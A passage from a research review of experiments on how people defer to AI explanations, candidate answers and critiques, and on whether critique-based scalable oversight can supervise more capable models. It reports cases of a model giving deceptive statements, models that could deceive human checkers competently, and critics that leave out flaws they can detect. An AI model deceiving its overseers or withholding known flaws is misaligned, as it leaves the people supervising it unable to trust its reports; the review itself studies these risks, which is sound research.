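| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People given a wrong explanation did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they apparently did not notice the difference. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted it.

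The size of the drop from 49% to 35% is uncertain. Each condition had 16 people, who each judged only four or five claims with a wrong explanation, and the drop is about 1.7 standard errors. The drop is more believable because Irons and colleagues later found a similar problem with explanations.

In about 41% of the cases where people overruled a wrong explanation, they did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, the claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then reported that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader could see the contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes. A better model would presumably contradict itself less often.

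Explanations for both sides gave people no single verdict to copy, and *q*₀ rose from 35% to 56%. But *q*₁ fell from 87% to 73%, because ChatGPT could also argue well for the wrong side. One false claim said that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. Torre ranks fifth, but the explanation in favour of the claim simply repeated that he was third, and some people believed it. On these figures, arguments for both sides give higher overall accuracy than a single explanation only if the model is right less than 60% of the time:

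73*a* + 56(1 − *a*) > 87*a* + 35(1 − *a*), which gives *a* < 0.60

Showing people the paragraphs along with the explanation did not solve the problem either. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they presumably read the paragraphs, but when ChatGPT was wrong they did no better than people who had only the paragraphs. Jain and colleagues likewise found that people avoided over-reliance when they saw evidence without the model's verdict.

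### Questioning the model

Si and colleagues gave people fixed text, but a person who can question the model might find its mistakes more easily. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in the first of two experiments in *Confirmation bias*, with 192 people recruited through Prolific. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. The researchers had asked the model every question beforehand, and chose the questions so that its guess was right on exactly three of each person's four.

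People first gave a probability for each option on their own. They then questioned GPT-3.5 freely and gave new probabilities. The instructions suggested ways to test the model, such as asking for specific facts before an answer, or starting a new conversation and presenting each option as a separate true-or-false question. Before the conversation, half of the people also read two model-written arguments, one for each option.

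People's accuracy rose from 55%, barely better than guessing, to 71%. The model's own guesses were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better to copy them. Each of the 192 people had one question on which the model guessed wrong, and the paper reports that 72 of them still answered it correctly. Accuracy when the model was wrong (*q*₀) was therefore 37.5%. Given the overall accuracy of 71%, accuracy when the model was right (*q*₁) must have been about 82%. Compared with copying every guess, people gained about 9 percentage points by correcting the model's mistakes and lost about 13 by rejecting its right answers.

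In 40 of the 72 corrections, people used good questioning to draw out a contradiction or piece together the answer. Those 40 cases make up about one in five of the model's mistakes. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, although its earlier guess had been wrong. In the remaining 12, people had made a slip, already knew the answer, looked it up elsewhere against the rules, or learned nothing useful. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently, or one whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

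The arguments for both options did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. They did make people more cautious: those who read them roughly tripled the odds they gave to the model's guess during the conversation, while those who did not raised the odds about fivefold. People who read the arguments were also more accurate when the guess was wrong. If both groups were equally accurate on the other questions, the four-point overall difference means a gain of about 16 points on the questions the model got wrong.

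That gain agrees with the result of Si and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence than its *p*-value (below 0.001) suggests, because it rests on one question per person and the researchers had not planned the comparison. A planned test of whether the arguments helped people distinguish right guesses from wrong ones found no effect.

### Twenty minutes of research

In the first experiment, people could check what the model wrote only against other things it wrote. For the second, Recchia and colleagues let people search the web and paid them well to do it. They hired 106 British freelancers who had already completed a small version of the task. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. The questions covered much the same subjects as before, with surgery as the medical topic.

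For each question, the freelancers first gave a probability for each option. They then read a long answer by GPT-4, which included reasoning and a chosen option. They knew that these answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 36 of the 48 were right. They gave new probabilities, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and then gave their final probabilities.

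Half of the freelancers also saw six questions to check, which GPT-4 had written about its own answer and marked as high, medium or low priority. One of the 48 items was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed only in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. The high-priority questions were about the exact meaning of each word, while the others were about the rest of the sentence and idioms.

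| What people had | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% | 4 points |
| The same, with questions to check | 73% | 6 points |
| Web research only (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |

The questions did not help. With about 50 people in each group and so little variation between people, the experiment was large enough to rule out an improvement of two percentage points. In the first wave, of 67 people, those with the questions did slightly but significantly worse (72% compared with 74%). In the second wave, of 39 people, the difference disappeared. People in the second wave had different instructions, could earn a $15 bonus for each right answer and had explicit permission to research for longer, though few did. The second wave was also smaller, which made a difference harder to detect.

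The questions did not reduce over-reliance either. People who saw the questions moved towards GPT-4's answer just as much as people who didn't when the answer was wrong, and less when it was right.

The ten people who worked without AI scored about the same on average as the people who saw GPT-4's answers, but the ten were not part of the random assignment, and their average could easily be off by eight points in either direction. Their scores also varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Most people who saw GPT-4's answers scored close to its own 75%, as they would if they usually ended up agreeing with it. Seeing the answers may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the best, but ten people are too few to establish that.

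### Why checking increased confidence in wrong answers

Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. This happened in both groups, and in the second wave it happened despite the bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, suggesting that people became more confident in an answer's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

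*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the paper, includes accounts from the freelancers that suggest another reason for the same result. Several took the absence of contrary evidence as proof that the AI was right. One, who had found nothing that disputed the answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another had barely understood the legal question and leaned towards the AI because it was usually right.

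People can be right to become more confident in an answer after a search finds nothing against it. Suppose a search finds a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A person who starts out 75% confident that the answer is right (odds of 3 to 1) and finds no contradiction should move to odds of 3 × 95/70, or about 4 to 1, which is 80%. If they find one, they should drop to 3 × 5/30, or 1 to 2, which is 33%.

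Confidence should still fall on average over many wrong answers, though. In this example, the log odds rise by 0.31 in 70% of the searches and fall by 1.79 in the other 30%, for an average fall of about 0.32. The same holds whatever the numbers, provided people know how informative their searches are. Since the freelancers' average confidence rose, they must have misjudged what they found or failed to find. Someone who wrongly believed a search would expose 80% of wrong answers would go from 75% to about 93% confidence after finding nothing.

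Confirmation bias may be only part of the explanation. Websites may also be misleading or hard to interpret on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, in which case people who saw no AI answer would have tended to choose the same wrong option. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need to compare aided people with a large unaided group on only those questions.

Recchia and colleagues offer three reasons why the questions to check did not help. First, many of the questions were poor. For each of the 12 wrong answers, an expert judged which of the six questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. On average, only 39% of the questions were, and only 55% of the questions marked high priority. Second, the questions may have added to people's mental load, so that some worked through them mechanically instead of thinking for themselves. Third, the topics may have been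 too specialised to master in 20 minutes, even with good directions.

The Lojban example also suggests that the questions can miss omissions. Four of its six questions ask whether something GPT-4's answer states is true. If an answer is wrong because it leaves out an exception to a legal rule, checking its individual statements will mostly confirm them. One freelancer described checking answers this way, researching each question and seeing whether the result agreed with the AI. Questions about what the answer leaves out might work better, but this experiment did not compare the two kinds.

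The shorter paper cautions that its null results apply only to the simple methods it tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight more broadly. It also notes that the strong confirmation bias might not appear with better methods, or with judges who know the subject.

### Candidate answers and delegated subtasks

The largest set of figures on this question comes from a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, which covered 3,957 items from eight datasets. For some items, raters judged whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. For others, they answered questions about cultural facts or judged which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people rated each item in each condition, and the researchers took the most common answer as the human verdict.

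In one condition, raters saw candidate answers from Claude Sonnet. In another, they worked through subtasks that Gemini had partly filled in, then reviewed its draft of the final answer. The table compares raters in each condition with unassisted raters. The figures in the third column can be calculated from those in the other columns.

| Help | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy on all items |
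|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 36.7% → 20.6% | 76% → 84% (+7.3 points) | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Delegated subtasks | 36.2% → 21.8% | 78% → 89% (+11.5 points) | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed with candidate answers and rose slightly with subtasks, but *q*₀ fell by about two fifths in both conditions. Unassisted raters could have corrected the model on roughly 500 of the 3,957 items, compared with about 280 for raters who saw candidate answers. Showing candidate answers would therefore remove nearly half of the corrections that raters could contribute if a developer combined their verdicts with the model's.

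One consequence was that raters approved unsafe plans more often. On unsafe, detailed plans for household robots, unassisted raters gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time. That fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Only 11 people rated these plans without help, so a few unusually strict individuals could account for part of the difference.

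In Shi and colleagues' study, raters seldom picked the right answer when the model's top candidate was wrong and another candidate was right. Of those who chose a listed candidate, only 11% picked the right one on the deception dataset and 16% on the dataset of preferred replies. The researchers had hoped that seeing alternatives would help raters recognise a wrong answer.

In one item, for example, an AI assistant gives a user an answer that assumes the user is male, then says that it has no information about the user's gender. The reference verdict is that the second message is deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. The rationale for "no" (not deceptive) was a plain statement that the assistant truthfully said it lacked the information. The rationale for "yes" was only a tentative suggestion that the earlier answer had implied a gender. Two of the three assisted raters chose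 "no". The answers appeared in random order and the model's confidence was hidden, but the wording still revealed which answer the model preferred.

Subtasks could also steer raters. For one pair of replies to a user, Gemini wrote subtasks asking which reply showed more empathy and which was better overall, and chose the same reply for both. All three assisted raters chose that reply, while all three unassisted raters had chosen the other, which the user preferred. The subtasks mostly restated a single judgement, though they looked like independent checks.

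Shi and colleagues collected data for the conditions in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random, so the comparisons are observational. Within each dataset, different people worked in each condition, and some groups may have been more able or more careful than others. Accuracy fell on items where the model was wrong and rose on items where it was right, as it would if raters were following the model. Differences between the groups alone would not easily explain this, because a weaker group should do worse on both kinds of item.

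The study counted the model as right or wrong by the answer it gave separately, which could differ from what a particular rater saw. On two of the datasets, the model could search the web for its own answer, but the assistant could not. On one of these, a set of questions that call for web searches, candidate answers lowered raters' accuracy by 26.3 points. Some of those raters probably followed wrong candidates on questions that the study counted the model as getting right.

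*Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found no fall in *q*₀. People saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the items where the model was least confident. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second rise was not significant. The test set had 122 items, so these gains amount to about eight and four extra right answers, respectively.

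The choice of items may explain the difference between the two studies. When a model is unsure, its second answer is more likely to be right, and its argument for the first is likely to be weaker. Shi and colleagues gave help on every item, including those on which the model was confidently wrong. In the earlier study, people without help also got only 28.4% of the items right, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

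### Who defers, and to which mistakes

Experience with the subject seems to offer some protection against wrong suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited through Prolific made decisions about tutoring, some with AI suggestions. People who saw a wrong suggestion made more mistakes than people who saw none, whether the suggestion came as a label, written reasoning or highlighted text. The Prolific group followed wrong suggestions more often than the tutors in most conditions, including when they saw only a label. The two groups did not differ significantly when the suggestion came with written reasoning and no highlighting, so a good argument may persuade even people who know the work.

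About 1,200 of the people who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues had first answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. Those who were more sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong figures and rejected more right ones, but were more accurate overall. A developer could use such a survey to choose raters, though the study only shows that scepticism and accuracy are correlated, and making a trusting person more sceptical might not make them more accurate.

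Seeing the AI make mistakes early on did not help people reject its wrong suggestions later. In that study, the first three suggestions were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the other half. Both groups went on to accept about the same share of wrong suggestions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not help either.

The kind of mistake mattered more. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. The study had no unassisted group, so some of these errors may simply be hard to spot. But the most serious errors in long answers are often of this kind, and a rater who cannot check a claim can do little except trust it or guess.

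Another proposed remedy is to make people stop and think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that made people question an AI-written plan. People whose prompts were about the plan's assumptions judged most accurately whether it contained errors, but their advantage was significant only over people whose prompts asked "what if" questions, and not over people with no prompts. As with the questions to check in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, which questions people are asked may matter more than whether they are asked any.

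### Would critiques reduce deference?

None of these studies tested critiques, and the kinds of help they did test encourage raters to believe different things than critiques do.

| Help | What it supports | What happens if the rater simply follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation with a verdict | The model's verdict | The rater repeats the model's mistakes |
| Explanations for both sides | Each verdict in turn | The more persuasive side wins |
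| Questions to check | Neither side openly | The rater checks what the model thought of |
| Candidate answers | Mostly the model's favourite | The rater repeats the model's mistakes |
| Filled-in subtasks | The steps towards the model's answer | The rater repeats the model's mistakes |
| Critiques | The view that the answer is flawed | The rater rejects sound answers |

A critique should make raters less inclined to defer to an answer, because it argues against it. The freelancers who trusted GPT-4 did so partly because they had found nothing to contradict it, and a valid critique would have given them something that did. People also did better on questions the model got wrong when they saw opposing arguments, which suggests that hearing the case against an answer helps. The most direct evidence is the 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which critiques helped raters find more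 of the intended flaws in misleading answers.

However, raters may then defer to the critic. A critic that always finds fault will be wrong about every sound answer, and a rater who trusts it will raise false alarms. Workers given GPT-4's list of possible errors did this in the STORYSUMM study. For critiques, the counterpart of *q*₀ therefore includes accuracy on sound answers paired with plausible but invalid critiques.

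The critic can also miss the flaw that matters, especially if the same model wrote the answer, since it may fail to detect its own mistake. A rater who sees eight small complaints may conclude that the answer has no large problem, much as the freelancers were reassured when their searches found nothing. This effect could be hidden in the overall figures. Suppose that unassisted raters find the main flaw in 50% of flawed answers. Assisted raters find it 80% of the time when the critiques include it, but only 30% of the time when they don't, because the raters search less. If the critiques include the main flaw for 60% of the answers, assisted raters find it in 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60% of cases. Assistance then looks like a ten-point improvement, even though it makes raters much worse at finding the flaws that the critic missed.

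An experiment could measure how much raters rely on a list of critiques to mention every flaw. It would write a known flaw into each answer, then remove every critique that mentions it from half of the lists, chosen at random. Raters who still search for flaws themselves would find it about as often with such a list as raters with no list. If raters given these lists found it less often, the difference would directly measure their reliance on the list.

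## How much can small rater pools and short tasks establish?

A small study can show that critiques helped the people who took part, but it is much weaker evidence of how much critiques would help other raters, or the same raters after months of use. The 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues has both limits, because its rater pool was probably small and each task took only minutes. Two recent experiments in peer review involved thousands of reviewers, but neither measured whether help from a model led them to find more real flaws.

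### The 2022 contractors

The 2022 raters were hourly contractors, mostly native English speakers, who discussed tasks with the researchers over Slack. The paper's acknowledgements list 19 contractors who supplied data for the whole project, and the word "including" before the list suggests there were others. The paper has no separate count for the critique experiment. At least seven people must have taken part, because each question needed six raters who had not seen the text, plus the contractor who wrote the question and two of its answers.

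Measuring how much the benefit varied from person to person would require rater identifiers, which the researchers don't mention among the data they released.

The same pool of contractors also wrote the critic's training data and the misleading answers, and judged which critiques were valid. Suppose the contractors treated any missing name as a flaw. The critic would have learned to point out missing names, the raters would have accepted those critiques, and those judging validity would have called them valid. Every measure in the experiment would have improved, even if readers outside the pool did not care about the names. It would be just as hard to detect a kind of flaw that the whole pool overlooked.

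The contractors were also unusually experienced. The critic's training data included 41,724 judgements of whether a model-written critique was helpful. If the 19 named contractors had shared that work equally, each would have made about 2,200 judgements. People with that much practice are probably better than newcomers at rejecting bad critiques, but also better at finding flaws without help. Critiques could therefore help new raters more or less than they helped these contractors.

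### Why more texts cannot replace more raters

Some of the error bars in the 2022 paper come from bootstrapping over passages. Researchers draw passages at random from their own experiment, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the result. After many repetitions, the spread of the results indicates how much the finding depends on the choice of passages. But every repetition uses the same raters. Differences between them add some scatter, but the calculation treats the raters of each passage as new people. If the same five raters read 1,000 passages, the error bars would be tiny but wouldn't show how a sixth rater might differ.

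A simple model includes both sources of uncertainty. Suppose that *J* raters each work both with and without critiques, and that the benefit varies between raters with a standard deviation of τ. Let σ be the remaining scatter between individual comparisons, and *n* the total number of comparisons. Then:

standard error of the average benefit = √(τ²/*J* + σ²/*n*)

Having the raters read more texts shrinks only the second term, so the standard error can never fall below τ/√*J*.

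In the early 2022 trial, raters with eight critiques recorded 0.57 more flaws per answer than raters with none. No study of critiques appears to have reported τ. If, for illustration, τ is 0.5 flaws and the benefits follow a bell curve around that 0.57 average, about two thirds of raters would record between 0.07 and 1.07 more flaws per answer with critiques, and roughly one in eight would record fewer.

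| Raters | Lowest possible standard error (flaws per answer) | As a share of the 0.57 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 39% |
| 19 | 0.11 | 20% |
| 400 | 0.025 | 4% |

The finding that raters record more flaws is still well supported under these assumptions. The gain has a standard error of about 0.094, calculated from the published standard errors. Adding the variation between 19 raters raises this to √(0.094² + 0.115²), or about 0.15, and the gain is still almost four times its standard error. With five raters, it would be a little over twice its standard error.

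The evidence that critiques help raters find planted errors is more fragile. Raters found the intended flaw 18 percentage points more often with critiques, with a standard error of about 7 points. If the benefit varied between 19 raters with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would rise to about 8.4 points, and the gain would be just over two standard errors above zero. With ten raters and the same variation, it would be slightly under two. This result most needs repeating with new raters because it concerns errors that really exist.

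The minimum standard error is higher if each rater works in only one condition, because differences in raters' habits then also affect the comparison. Suppose ten raters see critiques, nine do not, and the number of flaws a rater usually records has a standard deviation of 0.5 across raters. Even if critiques helped everyone equally, the standard error could not fall below 0.5 × √(1/10 + 1/9), or about 0.23. A study with few raters should therefore have each rater work in both conditions, with different texts in each.

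The number of texts also limits what a study can establish. If 400 raters all judged the same ten summaries, their ratings would provide little evidence about other summaries. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues estimated how much people's confidence in the right answer varied between people and between questions. On a log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.29 between people and 0.85 between questions, so a few questions would have given a less reliable estimate of the average than a few people. However, these people had all seen the same GPT-4 answers, which may have made them more alike than unassisted raters would be.

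### Choosing the number of raters in advance

Researchers can use a power analysis to decide how many people they need. Power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Recchia and colleagues ran a power analysis before each of their experiments. For the first, they calculated that 192 people would give them 85% power to detect a difference in accuracy of a fifth of a standard deviation between people who had questioned the model and the model alone. They found a difference of almost exactly that size, but the model alone was more accurate.

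For the second experiment, the researchers simulated the study and estimated that 106 people would give 90% power to detect four more correct answers out of 48, or about 8 percentage points. By a standard formula, this implies they expected a standard deviation between people of about 13 points. The observed standard deviations were 4 and 6 points in the two groups, so the experiment could detect much smaller effects than planned. A power analysis for a study of critiques should therefore draw on a pilot with both assisted and unassisted raters, since help may change how much people's scores differ.

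This kind of planning is rare in research on long AI-written text. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), Mei, Hsu and colleagues examined 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate such text. None used a power analysis to set its sample size. The papers that reported the figures had a median of three raters and 170 samples, so the 2022 experiment was larger than most studies of its kind. With three raters and τ at 0.5 flaws, the standard error could not fall below 0.29, about half the gain in the early 2022 trial.

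Many of the papers also left out details that could affect the verdicts. Of the 284, 23% did not report how many raters they used, and only about half included the guidelines that raters followed. Only 6% filtered out low-quality responses, for instance with attention checks. The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details that Mei and colleagues looked for, even though they counted brief mentions.

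The audit covers what researchers report, so it does not measure how much each detail changes people's judgements, but other experiments give some idea. Beck and colleagues, for example, found that people rejected fewer AI-extracted figures when they had to type in a correction. If readers don't know whether raters had to justify a low score, they cannot tell whether a high average reflects good summaries or reluctance to do the extra work. The audited papers also used yes-or-no judgements, choices between two texts, and two kinds of rating scale about equally often, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

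### What ten-minute tasks leave out

The 2022 task left little room for critiques to help, since it took people at most about ten minutes and, as OpenAI acknowledges, summarisation is not difficult for people. An easy task could understate how useful critiques would be on a hard one, where unassisted raters miss more, but it could also overstate their usefulness, because raters can check the critiques easily. Saunders and colleagues warn that positive results on an easier task may not carry over to harder ones.

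The length of the text affects both possibilities. The longest passages in 2022 had roughly 2,900 words, so a rater who doubted a critique could reread the whole passage. Raters can't reread a whole book for each critique of its summary. Under time pressure, a rater may accept a critique's claim that a character never visits Paris, because checking it would mean searching the entire book. Short passages are therefore a poor test of whether checking a critique of an answer about a long source is still easier than judging the whole answer.

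Fatigue may also affect how much critiques help. A rater on the fortieth summary of the day will probably read less carefully, which would make a good critic more valuable because there are more missed flaws to point out. But a tired rater may also copy critiques without checking them, which would make assistance more harmful. An experiment in which each person judges only a few answers cannot measure either effect.

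The benefit of critiques can also grow or shrink as raters gain experience. Raters may learn which of a critic's complaints are usually wrong, or improve so much on their own that they no longer need the critic. In Google DeepMind's study, the benefit of evidence from the web almost vanished once raters had more practice.

*ExCritique* (2026) illustrates the problem. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque asked 16 people, mostly PhD students, to look for problems in a model's explanations of its answers to questions about images. Each explanation had automated quality scores, and participants could also report scores that looked wrong. Each person spent ten minutes with an interactive visual tool and ten minutes with a spreadsheet-style display of much the same information. The tool helped people filter thousands of examples and inspect the evidence behind the scores, but it did not write critiques.

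Participants flagged an average of 2.44 problems using the tool and 1.69 using the spreadsheet. Across all 16 people, that is 39 problems compared with 27, a difference of 12, and the researchers did not verify that any of the problems were real. The 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from 0.04 to 1.47 problems, so the tool may have made almost no difference or nearly doubled the number flagged. A study would need about 77 people to narrow the interval to 0.3 problems on either side of the average, if they varied as much as these 16.

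Hossain and colleagues observed that people needed time to learn the tool, and predicted that its advantage would grow with use. One participant said that finding problematic examples became easy after a slow start. But people would also get faster with the spreadsheet, and ten minutes is too short to show whether they would improve more with the tool. A study that followed the same people for several weeks could test the prediction.

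Trust also develops over time, and a short session may end before a rater sees the critic fail. If a critic overlooks the most serious flaw in 2% of answers, someone who judges ten answers has only an 18% chance of meeting one such case, and so will probably have no reason to become cautious. Someone who judges 500 will probably meet about ten. That rater may become cautious after learning of the failures, but may also have stopped checking long before, after dozens of answers on which the critic was right.

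Recchia and colleagues addressed some of these limits. They thought the median of seven minutes per question in their first experiment might have been too short, so in the second they asked each person for a total of roughly 16 hours of research, spread over several weeks. Each participant also answered the questions in a different random order, so the researchers could check whether people relied on GPT-4 more or less as the weeks went by. Experiments on critiques could use the same design.

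### Two large trials in peer review

Large conferences have thousands of peer reviewers, who judge long, technical documents. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested model-written feedback at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. They randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 without it. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system based on Claude Sonnet 3.5 posted private comments on it. The reviewer could then revise the review or ignore the comments.

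Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Reviews selected for feedback grew by an average of 14 words more than the others. This average includes reviews by people who ignored the feedback and the approximately 16% of selected reviews that received none, mostly because the system classified them as not needing it. Two AI researchers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, but all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions.

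The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even with more than 11,000 papers, the difference has a standard error of roughly 0.9 percentage points, so the trial cannot rule out an effect of two or three points on the acceptance rate.

Thakkar and colleagues designed the system not to suggest new criticisms, so the trial did not test whether feedback helped reviewers find flaws in papers. It prompted reviewers to make vague comments more specific, rephrase unprofessional remarks, and look again at parts of the paper that might answer their questions. In one case, it in effect corrected a false alarm about missing content. A reviewer had asked how the method performed on the language model Llama, and changed the question to ask about Llama 3 after the feedback pointed out that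 the paper already had results for Llama 2. But the system rarely commented on misunderstandings, because the researchers required it to be certain and to quote the paper. They did not measure how many of the criticisms in the reviews were correct before or after the feedback.

A second trial tested rules on reviewers' use of AI, rather than a particular AI assistant. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), Kim, Deng and colleagues studied the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had two policies. The conservative policy banned reviewers from using language models, while the permissive policy let them use models to understand papers and polish their own writing. Among papers whose authors allowed either policy, the researchers randomly moved 1,686 to the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one.

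| Outcome | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, also rated reviews written under the permissive policy 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. About half of that difference disappeared after Kim and colleagues adjusted for review length. They caution that AI-assisted reviews might look better without being more accurate or useful.

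The researchers also randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to one policy or the other. On the 940 papers with reviews from both groups, average scores differed by 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 points on either side of zero. With so many reviewers, differences between individuals were no longer a serious problem.

Some reviewers broke the rules, which made the result harder to interpret. In a survey after the review process, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy admitted to using a language model, compared with 91.5% of those under the permissive policy. If the policy changed the behaviour of 69% of reviewers, as that gap suggests, using a model could have raised or lowered their scores by about 0.1 points on average. A text classifier showed a smaller gap. It labelled 48% of reviews from the randomly assigned conservative group as human-written, compared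 with 35% from the permissive group. If the policy changed the behaviour of only 13% of reviewers, the effect on their scores could have been as large as half a point. The true share probably lies between 13% and 69%, because the classifier cannot detect someone using a model only to understand a paper, and reviewers who broke the rules may have been less willing to answer the survey.

The ICML trial did not test critiques either. Even the permissive policy barred reviewers from asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, which a critic would provide. Nobody knew which flaws the papers contained, so the researchers could not count how many the reviewers found.

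Planted errors would make such a count possible. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw that researchers had inserted. If critiques raised that rate from about 1% to 5%, a trial would need about 350 reviews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. ICML 2026 had more than 90,000 reviews in its main track, so a small number of authors who volunteered to submit flawed versions of their papers could supply enough.

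## What do these results show about supervising more capable systems?

The raters in the 2022 experiment could read the whole text, and their task took at most about ten minutes. People who supervise a system more capable than themselves may be unable to work out the right answer however long they take. To conclude from the 2022 result that critiques would help those people too, one needs four premises:

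- Checking a critique is easier than finding the flaw.
- Critics improve at least as fast as the answers they criticise.
- If a model can detect a flaw, its critiques point the flaw out.
- Raters can tell valid critiques from invalid ones.

Critiques help raters less if the model fails to detect flaws, leaves them out of its critiques, or doesn't convince raters that they are real. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model can detect 90% of the serious flaws in its answers, its critiques mention 70% of those, and raters accept 80% of the valid critiques. Raters then learn of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about half, of the serious flaws. A critic that detects more flaws may therefore help little if it cannot explain them or if raters do not believe it.

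### Is a critique easier to check than an answer?

Saunders and colleagues support this premise with an analogy to computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much work they take. Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check, such as a large sudoku, which may take an hour to fill in but only a couple of minutes to check. In the analogy, the rater can do a limited amount of work and the model can do any amount. An unaided rater can supervise any task whose answers are easy to check. A rater with a critic can also supervise some harder tasks, because the rater only has to check critiques, and an answer passes if there is no critique that the rater would recognise as valid. Adding a model that criticises the critiques would let the rater supervise still harder tasks.

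In the analogy, one valid critique is enough to reject an answer, but a rater who accepts an answer has to assume that the critic would have found a valid critique if there were one. The analogy also assumes that raters judge critiques correctly, but in 2022 raters agreed no more often when comparing critiques than when comparing answers.

Some questions may have no part that is easier to check. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking how to solve climate change. Evaluating a proposal may raise a hard economic question, and answering it may require predictions about the effects of climate change.

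### Do critics keep up with the answers they criticise?

Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different ability, each of which wrote summaries and then criticised them. Raters found fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries free of flaws, compared with more than 30% of the best models'. The better models' flawed summaries were also harder to criticise, but these models still wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often than weaker models did of theirs.

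However, raters judged both the summaries and the critiques. If better models make subtler mistakes, more of those mistakes will get past both the critic and the rater, and raters would count the flawed summaries as sound. Looking only at summaries in which raters had found a flaw by themselves does not solve this, because raters least need a critic for flaws they can find without one.

Saunders and colleagues avoided the problem by using four artificial tasks that a computer program could mark: adding six-digit numbers, solving logic puzzles, putting words in alphabetical order and answering reading questions. The trend on these tasks was similar but less consistent. They saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would hold if models learned both to answer and to critique through reinforcement learning.

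In one study, large models improved their own summaries with the help of a good critique, while small models barely improved theirs. But large models did at least as well without critiques when they wrote several revisions and kept the one they judged least likely to have a flaw. They therefore did not need to describe a summary's flaws to improve it.

### Do critiques mention the flaws a model can detect?

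A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. People have the same difficulty: most can see at once that a photo shows a cat and not a dog, but would struggle to say how they know. To measure how much a model's critiques leave out, Saunders and colleagues used best-of-*N* selection, which means producing *N* answers to a question and keeping the one that looks best by some test. A better test keeps better answers. Their main results use *N* = 2 and compare three quantities:

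- *G*, for generation, is the average quality of the model's answers with no selection.
- *D*, for discrimination, is the quality of the answers kept when the model estimates how likely each one is to have a flaw.
- *C*, for critiquing, is the quality of the answers kept when the model writes a critique of each one and a person judges whether the critique is valid and how severe the flaw is.

The gaps between them are:

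- generator-discriminator gap: *D* − *G*
- generator-critique gap: *C* − *G*
- critique-discriminator gap: *D* − *C*

One of the paper's measures of quality is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer the selected answer to an unselected one from the same model, with ties counting as half. On this measure, *G* is 50%, and *D* and *C* can reach at most 1 − 1/(2*N*), which is 75% when *N* is 2. If *D* were 62% and *C* were 57%, *D* would be 12 points above *G*, *C* would be 7 points above *G*, and *D* would be 5 points above *C*. The 5-point gap would come from differences in quality that the model can detect but that its critiques do not convey to a person.

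Selecting summaries by critique improved them, but not as much as selecting by the model's own estimate of their quality. The difference between the two methods, called the critique-discriminator gap, stayed roughly constant as models improved. Better models wrote better critiques, but they also detected more flaws.

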